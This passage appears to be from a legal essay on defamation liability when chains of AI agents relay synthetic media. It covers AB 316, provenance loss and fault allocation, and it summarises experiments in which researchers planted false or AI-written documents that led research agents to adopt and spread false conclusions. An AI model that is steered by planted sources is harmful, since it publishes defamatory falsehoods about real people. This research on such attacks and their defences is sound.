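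This defence is weak for relays, because the page's owner can still fear liability. If she has to pay for her agent's careless mistakes about senators, she can tell it to avoid stories about senators, and readers lose the true ones too. In *Smith v. California*, the Supreme Court worried that liability would have the same effect on booksellers. Ayres and Balkin reply that the standard of protection is generally the same whether courts think about speakers or listeners, and that nobody excuses a malicious lie because some people want to hear it. But their reply doesn't help a reader who misses a true report because the owner became cautious.

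Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, doubt that the comparison with employees works. A legal agency relationship requires the consent of both sides, which software cannot give, and an agent that devises its own strategy weakens the control that makes employers liable. They would keep the law's traditional mental states and look for evidence of them in how the system operated:

- The goals that people set for the system are evidence of what they intended.
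- Its predictions, such as risk scores and logged warnings, are evidence of what they could have foreseen.
- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

Mukherjee and Chang would then map how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and use the map to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

Suppose the page's owner told her agent to post whatever would get the most views and never to wait for confirmation. The agent's log shows that it rated a clip of a senator as 70% likely to be fake and posted it anyway. Under *Operational Agency*, the senator could use the instruction and the log to argue that the owner was reckless, and so might win without a change to the constitutional rule. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the senator would not need the log if a reasonable owner would have set up the agent differently.

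Such evidence is hard to rely on because the operator usually holds it and can avoid creating it. An agent that never estimates whether a clip is fake leaves no incriminating score. Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, the missing safeguard could count against the owner, but it would be better evidence of carelessness than of recklessness. If everyone behind the agent acted reasonably, there is no fault for the victim to prove.

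### California's AB 316

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by a 2025 bill called AB 316, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

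The rule exists because an independent cause can free a careless defendant from liability. For example, a defendant might argue that the AI system's own decision broke the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis, nobody had yet tested this argument in court, so the bill was "largely preemptive". Defendants had instead relied on arguments such as the First Amendment and Section 230.

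TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability. The final text makes this unlikely, because defendants keep every other defence. They can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

The owner of the news page therefore could not defeat a Californian claim by arguing that her agent had chosen the source on its own. She could still argue that no reasonable check would have caught the fake, or that the firm that supplied the fake was careless. She would probably have to blame the firm rather than its agent, because the statute preserves arguments about the fault of a "person or entity" and an agent is neither.

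### Where provenance gets lost

The EU's marking duty does not cover all output in these chains. According to the European Commission, tool providers need not mark output meant exclusively for other machines if software processes it automatically and no person ever sees it. This is sensible for most messages between agents, since watermarking a message doesn't protect anyone if it is never read.

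A message between agents can shape what the public reads. Suppose one agent watches a synthetic clip and sends short notes on it to a second agent, which turns them into an article. The notes need no mark if only software ever sees them, but the article does. If the article concerns a matter of public interest and nobody reviewed it, the page must also label it. Readers would learn from the mark and the label that AI wrote the article, but not that the clip it describes was synthetic.

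Marks also disappear by accident, and small losses add up. Suppose a clip passes through four steps, and each step keeps the mark on 90% of the marked items that reach it. The share that arrives with a mark is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. If 100 marked fakes entered the chain, a page that relied on marks alone would miss 34 of them, which would do $17,000 of harm at $500 each. For 90% to arrive marked, each step would have to keep about 97.4%.

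A single step in a chain can remove every signed record of an image's origin. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) found no signed records in images from the social network X, because X removes metadata on upload. An invisible watermark was still detectable in 36 of 200 images from one OpenAI model. Many of the others had probably never had one, since OpenAI was still introducing it.

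Agents also lose records when they handle text. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through a chain of five agents, attaching a record of each claim's source, evidence and history. When the same model ran all five agents, between 84% and 94% of the outputs at each stage reproduced the record correctly. In a chain of five different models, one model did so in only 65% of its outputs. The researchers measured each stage separately. If lost records stayed lost and the losses were independent, the same-model rates would leave about 66% of records intact after four agents and 60% after five.

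The test was strict and counted a badly formatted answer as a failure even if the source was right. Ordinary software could avoid many of these losses by copying the record directly instead of having a model reproduce it.

### Do agents notice false sources?

Researchers have tested agents more often on whether they accept false claims than on whether they recognise AI-generated material. Accepting a false claim is the mistake that matters in a defamation case.

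*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models on small fictional internets, so that they could not answer questions from memory, and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 65.1% of questions correctly without the false article and 18.2% with it. It searched hardly any more when the article was present, and the models generally stayed confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool answered 98% correctly without the article and 93% with it, though only a few took part. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and current models are much more capable, so its score is a poor guide to how agents perform now.

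Newer models have made similar mistakes, however. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents 100 tasks and added AI-written documents that supported a false conclusion. Without these documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did. When the false material was available from the start, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Agents also trusted documents that looked like academic papers more than ones that looked like social media posts.

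Zhu and colleagues used only documents that five models with search access had all judged misleading. Three of those models also ran the main agents, so the agents adopted conclusions that their own models could reject when asked directly. This helps a victim trying to prove carelessness, because it suggests that the operator could have had a model check the central claim separately before publishing.

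Such checks are far from reliable. On one of the systems, between 60% and 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion when no defence was in place, depending on the model. An instruction to verify evidence reduced this to between 37% and 57%, and having a second agent review the report reduced it to between 20% and 58%. With both defences it was between 15% and 62%, and one model did worse with both than with either alone.

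A check that misses most fakes can still be worth its cost. On the news page, where an unchecked item does an average of $5 of harm, a ten-cent review that catches a quarter of the fakes prevents an average of $1.25 of harm per item. An operator who skipped the review would be negligent under Learned Hand's test, even though an operator who ran it would still pass on three quarters of the fakes.

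Adding more agents does not necessarily reduce the effect of false information. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) found that a relevant false passage reduced a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. When three agents debated and one of them had read the passage, the group did no better than a majority vote among three agents that never talked. A one-sentence warning that the material might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when the agents voted, without significantly reducing accuracy when the material was true. Operators therefore have little excuse for omitting such a warning.

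Claims also change as agents repeat them. Cao and Dou took claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and asked each agent to summarise the claim for the next. After five different models had summarised them, 31% of the claims kept their meaning and 21% contradicted the original. When each agent also received a record of the claim's source and history, 96% kept their meaning. The models were small, and the surrounding software appears to have supplied a correct record at each stage, so a real chain that loses records would probably do worse.

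Sometimes an agent repeats a false claim without endorsing it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had AI writers produce articles over five rounds from a mix of true and false material. When the writers also received their own earlier articles, the share of final-round articles containing the complete false claim rose by 7.29 percentage points, but the share endorsing it fell by 8.33 points. The writers more often attributed the claim to someone else or left it unresolved.

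Under the American rule on repetition, adding "according to reports" to an accusation in an article gives the agent's operator little legal protection. Another agent that draws on the article may also repeat the accusation without the qualification.

All these experiments used text. An agent that receives a video would also have to judge the footage, and the detectors it might use are still weak.

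### One clip and four firms

Suppose an anonymous account posts a synthetic video of a restaurant owner admitting that she serves spoiled meat. The tool provider has attached a signed record showing that AI made it. The clip then goes through four firms, each with its own agent:

1. A search firm's agent finds the clip, opens the record and converts the file to a smaller format, which removes the record. It passes the clip on with a note that the video "appears to show" an admission.
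2. A writing firm's agent produces a story saying that she admitted it.
3. A syndication firm's agent delivers the story and the clip to subscribers, unchanged.
4. The news page's agent publishes both without checking anything.

The restaurant owner writes to the page's operator, who removes the story within an hour. By then she has lost $20,000 in bookings. She cannot find the person who made the clip, and the tool provider did what the marking rules required.

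Under strict liability, the page is clearly liable because it passed the clip on. The other firms could argue that they passed it only to software, and defamation requires a person other than the victim to receive the statement. A legislature that wants them to share the loss should say that sending an item to another firm's agent counts as passing it on. All four would then be liable.

How much she can collect from each firm depends on the rule for cases with several defendants. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the two main American rules in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from any one firm, which can then claim contributions from the others. Under proportionate liability, each firm pays only its own share. With no fault to compare, a court might divide the loss equally, at $5,000 per firm.

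Under negligence, each party's share depends on how careless it was. Suppose the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the search firm for discarding the record, 30% to the writing firm for presenting an appearance as fact, and 20% to the page's operator for checking nothing. The jury assigns none to the syndication firm, because nothing in the finished story would have made a careful distributor suspicious.

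If the search firm is bankrupt, someone else has to bear its $10,000 share. Nguyen and colleagues cite an American case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which the court divided the missing share between the two remaining defendants in proportion to their fault, so that 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. By that method, the writing firm's 30% becomes 60% and the page's 20% becomes 40%.

Under knowledge-based liability, the victim would bear the whole loss, because nobody at any of the firms knew about the clip until she wrote, and the page's operator then acted promptly.

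| Rule | Search firm | Writing firm | Syndication firm | News page | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, equal shares | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, search firm bankrupt, joint and several | $0 | $6,667 | $6,667 | $6,667 | $0 |
| Negligence | $10,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, search firm bankrupt, joint and several | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $0 |
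| Negligence, search firm bankrupt, proportionate | $0 | $6,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Knowledge-based liability | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |

The last row assumes that a firm knows only what its people know, but the search firm's agent had opened a record showing that AI made the video. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and Ayres and Balkin's principle suggests the same rule for agents. Under that rule, the search firm would be treated as having known that the clip was synthetic and could owe the full $20,000. The rule would also need to cover firms that build agents to skip such records, or it would reward them for doing so.

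The negligence rows also assume that somebody was careless. If the clip had never had a record, the writing firm's agent had kept the words "appears to show", and the page had run every sensible check, the victim would bear the whole loss under negligence too.

### Contracts, insurance and logs

Firms in a chain can agree in advance who will bear such losses. Nguyen and colleagues expect companies to do this when one builds an AI model and another offers it to the public. However, supply contracts often cap the supplier's liability. If the writing firm's contract caps its liability at $2,000, a page owner who has paid the victim $20,000 may have to bear much of the difference. An agent may also take an item from a source with which nobody has a contract. The page's owner can prevent this by limiting her agent to suppliers that have agreed to cover losses, but she would lose some of the benefit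 of letting it search freely.

Insurance is harder to price for agents than for human editors, because agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. The company that relays a million clips a month could predict its bill of about $5 million to within 2% in most months only if the fakes arrived independently. If each deceptive source instead fooled the company's agents 100 times, the fakes would arrive in batches of 100. The average bill would be the same, but in a typical run of 20 months the monthly bill would stay only within about 20%, or $1 million, of that average. An insurer would have to hold more money in reserve and charge for it, or require its customers to use varied models and sources.

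The restaurant owner will struggle to prove which firm removed the signed record, since she sees only the page. American law dealt with a similar problem on the railways. Under the Carmack Amendment of 1906, the owner of goods damaged on a journey over several lines could claim from the railway that had first accepted them. That railway then had to recover the money from whichever one had caused the damage. For synthetic content, the last firm in the chain is the convenient one to sue, because the victim can find it.

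The page would then need evidence against its suppliers. Each firm could log a hash of every file it received or sent, along with any marks it found. The logs would show that the clip reached the search firm with a record and left without one. If a firm had no log, a court could presume that the firm had lost the record, which would give every firm a reason to keep a log.

It is much harder to log how a source influenced an agent's judgment. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), some of the agents in a chain read a small set of social media comments. The comments shifted those agents' judgment, and some of the shift carried over to later agents. But the agents almost never restated the comments' claims, so someone reading only what they wrote would have missed the cause. A useful log therefore has to include everything each agent read. An investigator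 could then rerun the chain without the suspect source and see whether the result changed.

In the same experiment, withholding the comments from later agents reduced the shift by 54% over two handoffs. This seems to conflict with Cao and Dou's finding that agents do better when they receive a claim's history. A firm might get both benefits by passing on a record of the source without its full text, but neither team tested that.

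### How jurors treat the agent

People often blame whoever is closest to a machine. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, as Mukherjee and Chang recount. Someone harmed by a chain of AI agents might worry that jurors will blame the machine itself, which cannot pay damages.

Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as mock jurors. Each read two short cases, such as one in which a scammer cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping, and divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the company that offered the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

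About 36% of the participants had blamed the AI system in at least one case. One of them initially gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%, but later gave the victim 25%, the company 30%, the user 45% and the AI system nothing. If the company had taken over the AI system's share, it would have had 55%. American courts usually reduce a victim's damages by the victim's own share of the fault, so on a $100,000 loss this victim would recover $75,000 instead of $90,000.

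In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI system, some of the system's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead of the company. This is partly because removing one party and keeping the others in proportion raises each remaining party's percentage. After allowing for that, the user or the victim still received extra blame in 27% of the answers.

The participants answered individually online and did not deliberate as real jurors would. None of the cases involved someone who only passed on content. If the pattern also holds for such people, a news page that uses another company's agent could take some of the blame for a badly built product, and a victim could lose money for having posted the videos used to clone her voice.

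Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors shifted blame to a user with no money. But courts would still reduce her award by any share of the blame that jurors assigned to her.

Employment cases offer another solution. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two shares. Courts could similarly let jurors assign fault to an AI agent, then add that share to the share of the company that ran it. In the four-firm chain, each firm would take on its own agent's share, and jurors who blamed an agent would have no reason to shift that blame to the victim.
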